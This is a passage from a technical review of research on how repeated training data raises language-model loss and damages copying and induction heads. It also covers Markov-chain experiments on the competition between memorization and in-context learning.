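Doubling the model therefore nearly halves the worst repeat count. For 800 million parameters, the formula gives about 66, reasonably close to the 100 or so that Hernandez and colleagues found with a different architecture and budget. But they found that the harmful range depends less strongly on model size, falling roughly as N^−0.5. The difference may come from the training budgets or noise in either fit.

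The formula can't hold for much larger models. It predicts a worst repeat count of two at about 30 billion parameters and one at about 62 billion, where nothing repeats. In the team's fit, the worst pool grows as N^1.84, while total tokens grow only in proportion to N at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, so the pool would eventually exceed the tenth of the data reserved for it. Chudnovsky and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the formula as an exact prediction at large sizes. They take the trend to mean that a model's capacity for memorization grows faster than compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. Their fit doesn't support that, because the worst pool grows as the 0.93 power of compute, slightly slower than compute.

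In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) saw a similar shift when a small corpus made up 80% of the training tokens. With medical text, for instance, the best of their original repeat counts was 12 for a 200-million-parameter model and 8 for a 520-million-parameter one.

### Compute-equivalent loss

An increase of 3% in the loss sounds minor, but improving a language model's loss by 3% can take a lot of extra compute. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore ask how much compute a model without repeats would need to reach the same loss. They first fitted a curve to six models trained without repeats:

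L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ · C^−0.317,

where C is the compute and 2.365 nats is the floor that the loss approaches with unlimited compute. If C* is the compute at which this curve reaches the loss of the repeated-data run, then

compute-equivalent loss = 1 − C*/C.

For the 344-million-parameter model, the fitted curve gives a loss of about 2.93 without repeats, which is 0.56 above the floor. At the worst repeat count, the loss was less than 0.1 nats higher. Loss falls so slowly with compute on this curve that the small increase is equivalent to using only 67% of the compute. Repetition therefore wasted about a third of the training, a compute-equivalent loss of 0.33. The compute-equivalent loss was 0.19 for the two smallest models, 0.21 for the next two and 0.26 for the 153-million-parameter model.

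These percentages are less certain than the existence of the peak. Six points are barely enough to fit a curve with three adjustable numbers. The results also depend on the estimated floor, since a 1% change in the distance to the floor changes C* by about 3%. Chudnovsky and colleagues say that the result for the largest model still holds if any one of the six points is left out.

Repetition did less damage in the 2026 experiment than in the 2022 one at the same repeated fraction. Under the Chinchilla rule, the 2026 result of a third less compute corresponds to a model about 18% smaller trained on 18% less text. In 2022, the 800-million-parameter model matched one 58% smaller trained on the same amount of text, so repetition wasted more than half of its compute. Model size may explain part of this gap, since the compute-equivalent loss rose with size in the 2026 experiment. The loss on new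 text also rose by at most 4.2%, well below the limit implied by the incentive argument. With a repeated fraction of 10%, memorizing lowers the overall training loss as long as the loss on new text rises by less than 11%.

Neither team tested whether stronger regularization would remove the peak, as it does in linear regression and image classifiers. Hernandez and colleagues say they didn't explore early stopping, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) or weight decay. They also chose their repeated text at random, so the results may not apply directly when developers repeat text because it is better than the rest.

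### Linear regression with duplicated examples

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak without a transformer, in a misspecified linear regression where the target depends on some features missing from the model's inputs. The training data contains n examples that appear once and d examples that appear r times each. The targets have no random noise, so the residuals come only from the missing features.

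Duplicates are harmful because their errors don't cancel. Across 100 different houses, features the model doesn't see raise some prices and lower others. If the model sees the same house 100 times, those features push the price in the same direction every time.

The formula for the test loss shows this most simply when the single and repeated examples spread along the same directions. Suppose that along one direction the squared coordinates of the single examples add up to a, and those of the repeated examples, counted once each, add up to b. The extra test loss from that direction is then

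h² · (a + r²b)/(a + rb)²,

where h² is the strength of the unseen signal. With rb worth of different examples in place of the copies, the numerator would be a + rb and the extra loss would be h²/(a + rb). The r² appears because the copies share the same error.

For 10,000 training rows, 1,000 of which are copies, and a model with 100 features, the general formula gives approximately the following results.

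| Repeated examples | Copies of each | Extra test loss, as a share of h² |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.8% |
| 11 | 90 | nearly 4% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2% |

With 10 copies each, there are enough different repeated examples for their errors to largely cancel. With 1,000 copies of a single example, the model fits that example's error almost exactly, but this distorts the fit in only one of its 100 directions. Loss is highest between these extremes, where each example is repeated often enough to distort the fit and there are enough different examples to distort it in several directions.

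In this example, doubling the number of visible features roughly halves the number of copies that raises loss the most, which matches the trend in the language models. In the team's simulations, the pool size that raised loss the most was also larger for models with more visible features.

The regression matches the language models less well on the length of training. Training length had little effect on the worst repeat count in the language models, and Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest that the number of single examples similarly has little effect on the regression's peak. But their formula implies that when copies make up a fixed tenth of the data, doubling the dataset roughly doubles the worst number of copies. The regression shows that the statistics of duplication alone can produce a peak, but it doesn't fully explain where the peak lies in language models. The team presents it as a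 toy model that leaves out attention, depth and the dynamics of training.

### Does the repeated text fill the model?

Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the damage peaks when the pool takes up a large share of the model's capacity. Neither they nor Morris and colleagues measured that share. The rough estimate below comes from neither paper, but it uses figures from both, including the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found for random tokens.

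A loss of 2.0 nats per token without memorization equals 2.9 bits per token, so storing the worst 100-million-token pool in the 2022 experiment takes about 290 million bits. An 800-million-parameter model can store about 2.9 billion bits.

| | 2022, 800 million parameters | 2026, 344 million parameters | 2026, 34 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst pool, in tokens | 100 million | 4.5 million | 50,000 |
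| Bits per token | 2.9 | about 4.4 | 6.9 |
| Bits in the pool | 290 million | 20 million | 0.35 million |
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 2.9 billion | 1.2 billion | 120 million |
| Share of capacity | 10% | 1.6% | 0.3% |

On this estimate, none of the models was close to full, since storing the pool would take about 10% of the capacity in the 2022 case and under 2% in the 2026 cases.

The share also varies between the two 2026 models, whereas a simple capacity limit would make it constant. Much of the difference comes from counting the vocabulary tables as parameters. Both models have a vocabulary of 151,670 tokens, and its tables take up 85% of the smaller model but only half of the larger one. Many rows in those tables belong to tokens that a small pool rarely uses. Without the tables, the shares are about 1.9% and 3.2%, which are closer together but still small.

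The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from far more exposures and probably overstates what these models could store. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 1 bit per parameter with 100 exposures. At that rate, the worst pool in the 2022 experiment would need 36% of the model's capacity, and the pool for the 344-million-parameter model would need 6%.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, adding junk text in the form of other invented biographies cut that figure by a factor of 20. The model in the 2022 experiment must have stored most of the pool, at a rate of at least about 0.3 bits per parameter, because its loss on the repeated text was approaching zero. If its capacity had also fallen by a factor of 20, the pool would have been about seven times too large for it. Ordinary web text may interfere less than biographies that closely resemble the ones the model has to remember.

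Given these uncertainties, a capacity limit remains possible in the 2022 case, but it is harder to reconcile with the 2026 experiment. There, the most damaging repeat count stayed roughly the same when training length varied up to sixteenfold, so the most damaging pool size grew with training length. If damage peaked when the pool filled a certain share of the model's capacity, that size would have stayed the same.

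A constant worst repeat count would make sense if the damage depends on when the model finishes memorizing. Suppose a model needs about 100 passes through a pool to memorize it. With 100 repeats, it finishes just as training ends, when the disruption is greatest. With 1,000 repeats, it finishes a tenth of the way through training and has the rest to recover. Recovery is possible, since the curves for a repeated fraction of 90% rise and then fall during training. Larger models memorize text after fewer exposures, which would explain why their worst repeat count is lower. To test this explanation directly, one could keep training a model from the worst repeat count on the same mixture and see whether its disadvantage disappears.

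A result from Allen-Zhu and Li fits both this account and the capacity account. When seven eighths of the tokens repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, the model learned the remaining facts as well as it did without the repeated text. It could presumably memorize so few people early in training, using little of its capacity.

Lost space also seems too small to explain the damage in the 2026 experiment. At 1 bit per parameter, storing the worst pool would take up 6% of the 344-million-parameter model, yet the model performed like one 18% smaller that was also trained on less text. In the 2022 experiment, the share of parameters lost depends on the capacity estimate. By the earlier rule that halving a model raises its loss by 10%, losing a tenth of the parameters would raise the loss from 2.0 to about 2.03, and losing 36% would raise it to 2.13. The measured loss was at least 2.2. The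 memorized text may also disrupt parts of the model it doesn't displace, since copying suffered far more than the average loss in the 2022 models.

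## What repeated text does to copying and induction heads

Copying is a good test of general ability because a procedure for copying works on any text, including text the model has never seen. Hernandez and colleagues found that training on repeated text hurt copying much more than it hurt everything else. If memorized documents only took up some of the model's capacity, the damage should have been about equal.

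### The copying test

The team pasted the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row and measured each model's average loss on the result. After the first copy, a model can predict nearly every token by finding the same place in an earlier copy and repeating the token that came next, as an induction head does.

A rise in loss on this text isn't directly comparable to a rise on ordinary text, so the team converted both into an effective model size. They ran the same tests on control models of many sizes, trained without repeated text. A damaged model's effective size is the size of the control model with the same loss.

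When 3% of the training data was repeated the most harmful number of times, models of several sizes copied text only as well as a control model three times smaller. On ordinary text, the same repetition reduced their performance to that of a model at most 1.15 times smaller. Repetition harmed copying more than overall loss at every repeated fraction, and far more at fractions between 3% and 20%.

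The conversion can exaggerate the difference. If tripling a model's size lowered its copying loss by only 2%, a 2% rise in copying loss would count as a threefold reduction in size, even though the model would copy almost as well as before. Effective sizes are therefore better for ranking harms than for judging how serious each one is.

The team also measured the loss on each successive copy, which doesn't depend on the conversion, using two-layer models trained with a repeated fraction of 50%. For most of these models, the loss fell gradually as the copies accumulated. At the worst repeat count, the loss was much higher and didn't fall at all.

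That model still learned almost nothing from the extra copies when the team shortened the passage from 1,463 characters to 125, so an inability to look back over a whole paragraph probably doesn't explain its poor copying. In-context learning on ordinary test passages also declined at the most damaging repeat count, though less than copying did.

### Damage to prefix matching

Hernandez and colleagues then tested whether the induction heads themselves were damaged, using the prefix-matching score to measure whether heads still attended to the right token. With a repeated fraction of 3%, they report an average reduction in effective model size of 32%, equivalent to a model 1.47 times smaller. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the same effect as a factor of two, without explaining the difference. Both figures fall between the factor of 1.15 for overall loss and the factor of 3 for copying.

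The extra damage to prefix matching appeared only at low repeated fractions, with one exception, and the team call this evidence less conclusive than the copying results. The exception was a model with 1.5 million parameters. At a repeated fraction of 50%, it had the overall loss of a 30,000-parameter model and the prefix-matching score of a 2,000-parameter one, and it could no longer copy paragraphs at all. Both equivalent sizes are far smaller than any model the team trained, so they depend on extending the fitted curves a long way.

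Performance on Python code showed almost the opposite pattern. Models trained on repeated English text did slightly worse on Python than their English loss would predict, but mostly when repeated text made up 50% or 90% of the training data. Damage to induction heads therefore can't fully explain the effects of repetition.

### Names in a single paragraph

The team also compared token-by-token predictions in attention-only models with one or two layers. They used a single copy of the *Harry Potter* paragraph, in which the names appear more than once.

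| Model | Token to predict | Probability without repeated text | Probability with repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | "ters" after "Pot", last three times | over 97% | under 4% |
| Two layers | "ley" in the second "Dursley" | 92% | 10% |
| Two layers | "leys" in the second "Dursleys" | 44% | 4.9% |
| Two layers | "ley" in "unDursleyish" | 68% | 0.4% |

The one-layer result is dramatic, but it can't show damage to induction heads, because a one-layer model has none. It copies with skip-trigrams, which are rules about particular tokens. One such rule might raise the probability of "ters" after "Pot" if "Potters" has already appeared, but the model needs separate rules for other names. So repeated text also damages a simpler kind of copying than induction heads perform.

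The two-layer results are more relevant. To predict "ley" in "unDursleyish", a model has to recognize a familiar name inside an invented word. Hernandez and colleagues call this fuzzy copying and regard failure at it as the expected effect of a disrupted induction head. However, they picked out the clearest cases. Over the whole paragraph, the difference between the two-layer models was less visible than the difference between the one-layer models, and the two-layer model trained on repeated text did slightly better on a few names.

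### What further training recovers

Further training on Python undid most of the damage, but the model still performed only as well as one 1.6 times smaller that had trained on Python from the start. Hernandez and colleagues give conflicting figures for the model before this further training. They report both 90% repeated text with a 73-fold reduction in effective size, and 50% repeated text with a 10-fold reduction.

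The figures before and after aren't strictly comparable, since the first measures loss on English and the second on Python. But the model did worse than one with no earlier training, so its training on repeated text had hurt its performance here.

Hernandez and colleagues don't report copying or prefix matching after the Python training, so it's unclear whether the induction heads recovered. The training offered plenty of opportunity for recovery, since the model went through 45 billion tokens of Python more than twice and programs constantly reuse names and phrases. If the heads did recover, the remaining damage must be somewhere else.

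### Do memorized text and induction heads compete for parameters?

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that repeated data shifts a model from generalizing to memorizing, and they propose studying how memorized data and induction heads compete for capacity. The disproportionate damage to copying supports this idea, as does the two-layer model that got no benefit from extra copies. In that model, a skip-trigram head seemed to have replaced the induction head entirely. This would resemble Jermyn's autoencoder, where a repeated example replaced a general feature.

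The evidence is correlational, because the same training runs produced both memorization and poor copying, and nobody changed one while holding the other fixed. The team looked for the fault in a two-layer model by measuring how much each head directly contributed to the score of each possible next token. They saw weak signs that the induction head had become less active and that other heads were interfering with it, but no clear evidence for either. They could still identify an apparent induction head in this damaged model, which doesn't fit complete replacement of the induction heads unless the two observations come from different models.

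Nobody has counted the parameters used for memorized text and for induction heads in these models. A rough estimate suggests the heads use too few parameters to be worth replacing. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a billion-parameter model in which 12 of the 128 attention heads reached prefix-matching scores above 80%. Each head in a model of this design has about 2 million parameters, so the 12 have about 25 million, or 2.5% of the total.

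At 1 to 3.6 bits per parameter, those heads could store 25 to 90 million bits. The most damaging pool in the 2022 experiment contained about 290 million bits, by the estimate in the previous section, so using every strong induction head for memorization would make room for less than a third of it. Losing those heads would also greatly harm the model's predictions. Induction heads can help predict a token when it completes a pair that has already occurred in the same passage, and Şahin and colleagues found that about 32% of the tokens in their training data did so.

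If memorization and copying do compete, interference seems a more likely cause than limited capacity. Updates that store a document could disturb weights that the copying circuit uses, even if the model has enough capacity for both. In the experiments on modular addition, giving the general task and the memorization task separate neurons let the general rule emerge in much smaller networks.

Some evidence suggests that large models keep recitation and copying partly separate. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split the MLP weights of a 7-billion-parameter language model into directions and ranked these by how sharply the average loss would rise if the weights moved along them. Directions that matter for only a few inputs rank low. In one layer, the lower-ranked half responded about 23% more strongly to memorized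 text than to other text.

Removing low-ranked directions suppressed recitation but also harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts. The model could still answer questions using facts given in the prompt. But Merullo and colleagues edited only the MLPs, so the induction heads kept their original weights. Recitation and the use of context might also have competed earlier in training, even if they are separate in the finished model.

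### Weaker pressure to copy

Repeated text could cause poor copying even without competition. Once a model can recite a document, copying from earlier in the document no longer lowers its loss, so the repeated text stops training the induction heads. Şahin and colleagues tested how much induction heads depend on this training signal by training a billion-parameter model while ignoring its loss on every token that an induction head could predict.

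In the model with no reward for copying, only one head reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 under ordinary training. Accuracy at copying random tokens was 66% lower by the end of training. Having fewer tokens to learn from didn't cause the drop. When training ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, copying accuracy after 5,000 updates was 93.5%, compared with 93.7% under ordinary training and 13.3% with no reward for copying.

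*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect when a separate module does the copying. In one test, the rest of the network had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. Training apparently produces fewer induction heads when something else supplies the tokens they would have copied. In a model trained on repeated text, memory could supply those tokens.

Memorization can help a model predict only the repeated text, so at a repeated fraction of 3% it removes at most about 3% of the training signal for copying. The random-token control removed about 32% of that signal, and copying hardly changed. Weaker pressure to learn copying could matter at repeated fractions of 50% or 90%, but it's a poor explanation for the results at 3%, where the damage to copying was most disproportionate. The control is imperfect because an accuracy near 94% could hide small differences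 that would show up in the loss.

The experiment also shows that the prefix-matching score can mislead, because a head can attend to the right place and still fail to copy. Of the ten heads that scored highest in the model with no reward for copying, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two under ordinary training. Such heads may explain why Hernandez and colleagues found more damage to copying than to prefix matching.

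A model that copies poorly may still retain other kinds of in-context learning. Hernandez and colleagues found that copying and induction heads decline together, which they regard as further evidence that the heads are the source of in-context learning. Şahin and colleagues tested models on tasks whose answers couldn't be copied from the prompt, such as naming the capital of Egypt after examples for other countries. Over 34 such tasks, the model trained without a reward for copying averaged 19.5%, and the ordinary model averaged 20.6%. If this result carries over to repeated text, a model could lose much of its copying ability but keep many other in-context abilities.

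### A distorted mix of data

Repetition also gives a few documents far more influence than the rest. Chudnovsky and colleagues attribute the higher loss in their language models to this distortion, and their linear regression has a peak even though it has no attention heads. The distortion could harm induction heads if it left the model with less of the text that trains them.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each training sample contributed to the formation of a given head in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential samples were full of internal repetition, such as markup, program code and meaningless strings. Removing up to 10% of the samples, chosen for high influence, delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random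 samples had almost no effect.

Hernandez and colleagues chose their repeated documents at random. When repeated text made up 10% of the tokens, the other 90% were still ordinary text, with its usual share of markup and code. Chen and colleagues' findings suggest that this is enough for induction heads to form normally. Aoyama and colleagues' work suggests the same, because they found that formation depends on how often and how reliably pairs of tokens recur within a passage, and repeating a typical document hardly changes those statistics. But Chen and colleagues didn't repeat anything hundreds of times, so their control doesn't show what happens once a model has memorized the random samples.

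### Slower formation, or later decline

The heads might also have formed late. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) analyzes a two-layer transformer that can predict a token from the context or from a memorized pairing of tokens. The memorized pairings work on common examples but fail on rare ones. The induction head forms later than it would if all the examples were rare, and the delay grows as rare examples become scarcer.

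A delay in the formation of induction heads is hard to reconcile with the timing in the larger language models. In the experiments of Olsson and colleagues, induction heads formed within the first 5 billion training tokens. Repetition hurt the 800-million-parameter model most when its repeated pool appeared about 100 times over 100 billion tokens. After 5 billion tokens, the pool had appeared only about five times, and the model was probably far from memorizing it. A delay is more plausible in small models, for which the most harmful repeat counts were in the thousands. Even there, most of the run remained for the heads to develop, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments the delayed heads eventually reached scores similar to the others.

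A late decline in in-context learning fits the timing better. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) describes small transformers that first solved a task from the context and then, over long training, came to rely on answers stored in their weights, even when the context was enough to solve the task. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) reports that some in-context abilities also fade in models trained on natural text. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the two strategies as both competing and cooperating, and reports that a change to the training examples made in-context learning last.

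Some decline in prefix-matching scores may be normal. In Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model, many heads reached high scores early in training and then fell back. Hernandez and colleagues report scores only for finished models, so their results don't show whether heads formed poorly or formed well and then declined.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

One experiment could test all these explanations. It would first train one model at its worst repeat count and a control model without repeats, measuring copying and prefix matching throughout both runs. Further runs would each change one variable.

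| Explanation | Change to the run | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition or interference | Give the repeated documents their own neurons | Copying recovers |
| Weaker pressure to copy | Ignore the loss on the repeated documents, so the model can't memorize them | Copying stays poor |
| Distorted mix of data | Replace exact copies with varied paraphrases | Copying stays poor |
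| Slower formation | Keep the data mixture and train for longer | Prefix matching rises late and catches up |

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) offers a way to make the first change by setting neurons aside for repeated text, and its tests include models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. A fair comparison would also need a model with the same number of extra neurons available to all documents. Interference would be the likelier cause if copying recovered only in the model with separate neurons, while lack of capacity would be likelier if copying recovered equally in both.

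No published study appears to have extended the 2022 measurements of copying and induction heads to larger language models trained on repeated documents. Chudnovsky and colleagues measured only the loss, and their largest model was smaller than the 800-million-parameter model from the 2022 study.

Existing public models could help test how repeated text affects induction heads. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained matched models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, with and without inserted passages that occurred up to 256 times, and found no loss of general ability. But they kept the inserted text to at most 0.08% of the training tokens to avoid the damage Hernandez and colleagues had seen at 3%. Healthy induction heads in these models would therefore be little evidence about the effects of heavier repetition.

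The competition is easier to observe in smaller transformers trained on artificial data. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies separate circuits for memorizing and generalizing, and describes conditions in which a model starts to generalize and later switches to memorizing.

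## When a transformer memorizes Markov chains instead of forming an induction head

The evidence from language models trained on repeated text doesn't settle whether memorization causes poor copying. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied a much simpler task, which a small transformer can solve either by forming an induction head or by memorizing. They changed the speed of each process separately to see which solution the transformer would learn.

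### Estimating a table or recalling it

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. Suppose a town's weather is either sunny or rainy. The chance of rain tomorrow is 10% after a sunny day and 50% after a rainy one. These probabilities make up the chain's table, and in the long run they produce rain on one day in six. In a second town, the chance of rain is 20% after a sunny day and zero after a rainy one. The second town also gets rain on one day in six, so only pairs of consecutive days can reveal which town a weather record comes from.

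Each chain had ten states, so its table contained 100 probabilities. Gibson and colleagues drew K tables at random before training and kept them fixed. Each training sequence was a new run of up to 256 states from one of the K chains. They trained a two-layer transformer, with one attention head and one MLP per layer, to predict the next state at every position, then tested it on new chains.

The network can memorize the K tables, but not the sequences, which are new every time. To use a memorized table, it has to identify which chain produced the current sequence and recall that chain's table. It can instead estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for unfamiliar chains. Either approach can use single states or pairs, which gives four strategies. The table below shows what each strategy would predict after a rainy day in the first town, given a long weather record.

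| Strategy | How it uses the record | Predicted chance of rain |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state estimation | Counts how often it rained | 17% |
| Pair estimation | Counts how often rain followed rain | 50% |
| Single-state recall | Identifies the town from the share of rainy days, then uses its table | 25% |
| Pair recall | Identifies the town from pairs of days, then uses its table | 50% |

Single-state recall predicts 25% because it can't tell the towns apart, so it averages their chances of 50% and 0%.

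With ten states, the ideal pair estimate is

(m + 1)/(n + 10),

where n is the number of times the current state has already occurred and m is the number of times the candidate state came next. If the current state has occurred 20 times and state 7 followed it eight times, the estimate for state 7 is 9/30, or 30%.

Recall has a lower training loss than estimation because identifying a chain takes fewer observations than measuring its probabilities. Two rainy days in a row rule out the second town, but accurately estimating the chance of rain after rain takes many rainy days. With 128 chains, an ideal predictor that uses pair recall comes close to its best performance after about 100 states, while ideal pair estimation becomes comparable only after about 10,000.

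Park and colleagues found the same four strategies in this setting in 2024. Gibson and colleagues later traced the circuits behind them and studied what determines which strategy a network uses.

### The circuits and what they share

Every network began with single-state estimation. Networks trained on few chains moved on to single-state recall and then gradually to pair recall, while those trained on many chains switched abruptly to pair estimation. The same four strategies appeared across a range of architectures and datasets, except that a one-layer network used neither pair strategy.

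To trace the circuits, the researchers took each connection between two components and replaced the information passing along it with its average over many sequences. They counted a connection as part of the circuit if this substantially changed the predictions.

An induction head does the pair estimation. It averages the states that followed every earlier occurrence of the current state, rather than copying the state that followed a single match. This average gives the estimated probabilities for the next state.

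The circuit for pair recall also starts with a head that attends to the previous state, so each position holds information about a pair. The first MLP turns each pair into a code, and the second attention head averages these codes over the whole sequence without looking for matches. Gibson and colleagues call this average a task vector. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current state to produce the memorized probabilities.

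The first MLP is essential here because it can give "rain after rain" its own code, which makes the average code depend on how often that pair occurs. If the code for a pair of days were just a vector for the first day plus a vector for the second, averaging the codes would preserve only the share of rainy days, which is the same in both towns.

The researchers tested this account by swapping task vectors. They ran a network on a sequence from one chain, saved the output of the second attention head, and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another chain. The network then applied the first chain's table to the second sequence's current state. Further tests suggested that the task vector mainly records which chain is likely, and doesn't store the pair counts.

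The traced induction head also used the first MLP, although induction heads can work without it. Both circuits therefore rely on a first layer that encodes pairs, and they differ mainly in whether the second attention head matches or pools. The traces come from separate networks, trained on 1,024 and 32 chains, so they can show that the circuits have the same components but not that they share weights. The evidence for reuse comes from networks trained on an intermediate number of chains, which used one circuit and then the other, and attended to the previous state in both phases.

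In networks with 64 or 128 chains, the connections traced for the memorizing circuit no longer reproduced the predictions well on their own. Adding more connections helped only a little, but swapping task vectors still worked.

### A race between learning speeds

Gibson and colleagues detected induction heads with a measure closely related to the prefix-matching score. The heads formed when there were more than about 94 chains. The researchers trained 64 networks on exactly 94 chains, varying only the random seed. Some formed an induction head early in training, and the others had not formed one after 50,000 updates.

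At this boundary, the induction head competes with single-state recall, the first memorizing strategy to appear. Memorizing takes longer when there are more chains, but the induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of their number. As a result, the induction head forms first when there are more than about 94 chains.

An early lead can be decisive even if the slower circuit would eventually predict better. Gibson and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified network that mixes the predictions of two circuits:

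prediction = θ · (prediction of A) + (1 − θ) · (prediction of B).

Suppose memorization (A) currently gives the correct next state a probability of 20%, and the unfinished induction head (B) gives it 12%. Training then increases θ, memorization's share of the mixture. The updates to each circuit are proportional to its share, so if θ reaches 0.9, the updates to the induction head are multiplied by only 0.1, and it nearly stops learning while memorization continues to improve.

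The researchers tested this explanation with two interventions. First, they cut the updates to the first layer's previous-state attention to a tenth of their normal size and trained for ten times as long. The induction head needs this attention, but single-state recall does not. The boundary roughly doubled, to about 190 chains. They then gave the second MLP a learned vector identifying the chain, which sped up memorization and raised the boundary about tenfold, to around 900 chains. In separate checks, each intervention changed the speed of its target circuit and had little effect on the other circuit.

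The first intervention, making updates smaller, is the cleaner test because it doesn't reduce how much a network can store, so a capacity limit can't explain why the boundary moved. Supplying the chain's identity speeds up memorization, but it also makes recall more accurate and removes the need to recognize chains, so the tenfold shift may not be due to speed alone.

The networks had spare capacity at the boundary, since those trained long enough could memorize nearly all of their chains when there were up to about 256. By a rough estimate, the transformer's weights, about 91,000 in total, could hold about 330,000 bits at 3.6 bits each. That is about 39 bits for each independent probability in 94 tables, far more precision than the predictions need.

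### Why the induction head appears suddenly

Because the outcome depends on timing, Gibson and colleagues also studied what determines when the induction head forms. They simplified the transformer to a few parameters, two of which matter most. One controls how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and the other how strongly the second layer matches that information to the current state. Neither seems useful without the other, so a network that starts with both at zero could in principle stay there.

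Two small regularities in the data get training started. First, in a random chain, the next state is slightly more likely than usual to be the same as the previous one, so training favors some attention to the previous state. Second, even when the first layer averages over all states so far, its output contains slightly more of the current state than usual at positions holding states that often follow it, so training also favors matching. Both effects are weak, so the loss hardly changes for a long time, then drops suddenly once attention to the previous state and matching are both strong enough to work together.

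When the researchers removed the first regularity by resampling one state near the end of each sequence, previous-state attention grew more slowly at first, as they had predicted. It then increased with the square of training time instead of linearly.

For sequences of length N, Gibson and colleagues' theory predicts that the induction head's formation time is proportional to N/log N. Doubling the length from 256 to 512 would therefore make the head take about 1.8 times as long to form. In the minimal model that Muşat and colleagues studied, doubling the length would quadruple the time. Their items and labels were independent, so their data probably lacked the regularities that help in Markov chains. The N/log N prediction failed when Gibson and colleagues used the optimizer and position encoding of their main transformer, so their theory explains why the head forms abruptly better than it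 predicts when the head forms.

### When the induction head gives way

An induction head that forms early in training may still disappear. If the number of chains is above 94 but below a second, much higher threshold, the network eventually switches from pair estimation to pair recall. Its training loss falls further, and its loss on new chains rises.

This is the reverse of grokking on modular addition, where the general circuit replaces memorization, apparently because it can fit the training data with smaller weights. On Markov chains, recalling memorized chains predicts the training data better than using an induction head, because it avoids the errors of estimating probabilities from a short sequence.

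The switch takes longer when there are more chains. Gibson and colleagues measured the delay from the formation of the induction head until the training loss fell below that of ideal pair estimation, which is impossible without memorization. The delay grew approximately as

1/(7,000 − K)².

By this formula, the delay is four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. At 7,000 chains it becomes infinite, so the induction head should last indefinitely.

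The threshold of 7,000 is an extrapolation. It's difficult to observe directly, because the training loss keeps declining slowly and a network that still generalizes might switch to memorizing later. A second estimate came from the share of chains that each network memorized. This share fell once there were more than about 256 chains, and a straight-line extrapolation reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

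Capacity is a plausible limit here. At 3.6 bits per weight, the network could store only about half a bit for each independent probability in 7,000 tables. To find the bottleneck, the researchers built a simplified version of the memorizing circuit and varied its parts. Adding a layer to the MLP that encodes pairs hardly changed the threshold, but removing one from the MLP that produces the predictions lowered it by a factor of ten. Enlarging the task vector raised the threshold steeply. Turning a chain's code into the right probabilities therefore seems harder than identifying the chain.

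The same stripped-down circuit can also generalize without an induction head. With a task vector of about 100 dimensions or more and enough different chains, it learned to store the estimated table in the task vector and read probabilities from it. The full transformer could do this too when the researchers forced its second attention head to pool evenly and made its vectors large enough. A network without an induction head may still use a general rule, so a low prefix-matching score alone doesn't prove that it has memorized its data.

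The task vector resembles the output of the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt studied in language models. Those heads also appeared after induction heads. Gibson and colleagues say that no one had yet found the circuit behind such task representations in large language models, so it's unclear whether similar circuits produce the two.

Recent work has found that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, generalize early in training and memorize later. Memorizing takes longer with more data, and beyond a certain amount of data, long training no longer leads to overfitting.

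### Earlier evidence from labelled examples

Before the Markov chain experiments, researchers had studied the same kind of competition with sequences of items and labels. A network can store each item's label in its weights, or find the item earlier in the sequence and copy its label. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning developed best when many classes were rare, when a class tended to recur within a sequence, and when the items in a class varied.

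*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* derives a formula for part of this effect. Suppose a share r of the tokens to look up are too rare to memorize. The rest have a usual partner that the model has memorized, but in a share v of cases a different token follows. Memorization then reduces the training signal for the induction head to a fraction

r + (1 − r) · v

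of what it would otherwise be. With 10% rare tokens and exceptions in 5% of the other cases, the fraction is 14.5%. Recurrence has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair occurs three times in the context instead of once, the signal roughly triples, provided that irrelevant pairs still far outnumber it. The derivation assumes an idealized transformer without MLPs.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, asked whether limited capacity or learning speed determines if a network memorizes or generalizes. They gave a one-layer transformer 100 items from a fixed set of K, each with one of two labels, and then asked for the label of one of those items. The network memorized the labels when K was far below 10,000 and learned to copy them from the context when K was far above it. Near 10,000, some random seeds led to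 memorization and others to copying, much as they did near 94 chains in the later experiment.

To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy built a simplified model in which an MLP memorizes labels, an attention head copies them, and the answer depends on the sum of the two outputs. The head has two adjustable numbers. One, β, controls how sharply it attends to the matching item, and the other, w, controls how much the copied label counts. Early in training, they change at the rates

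dw/dt = (c₁/N) · (e^β − c₂w),

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) · w · e^β.

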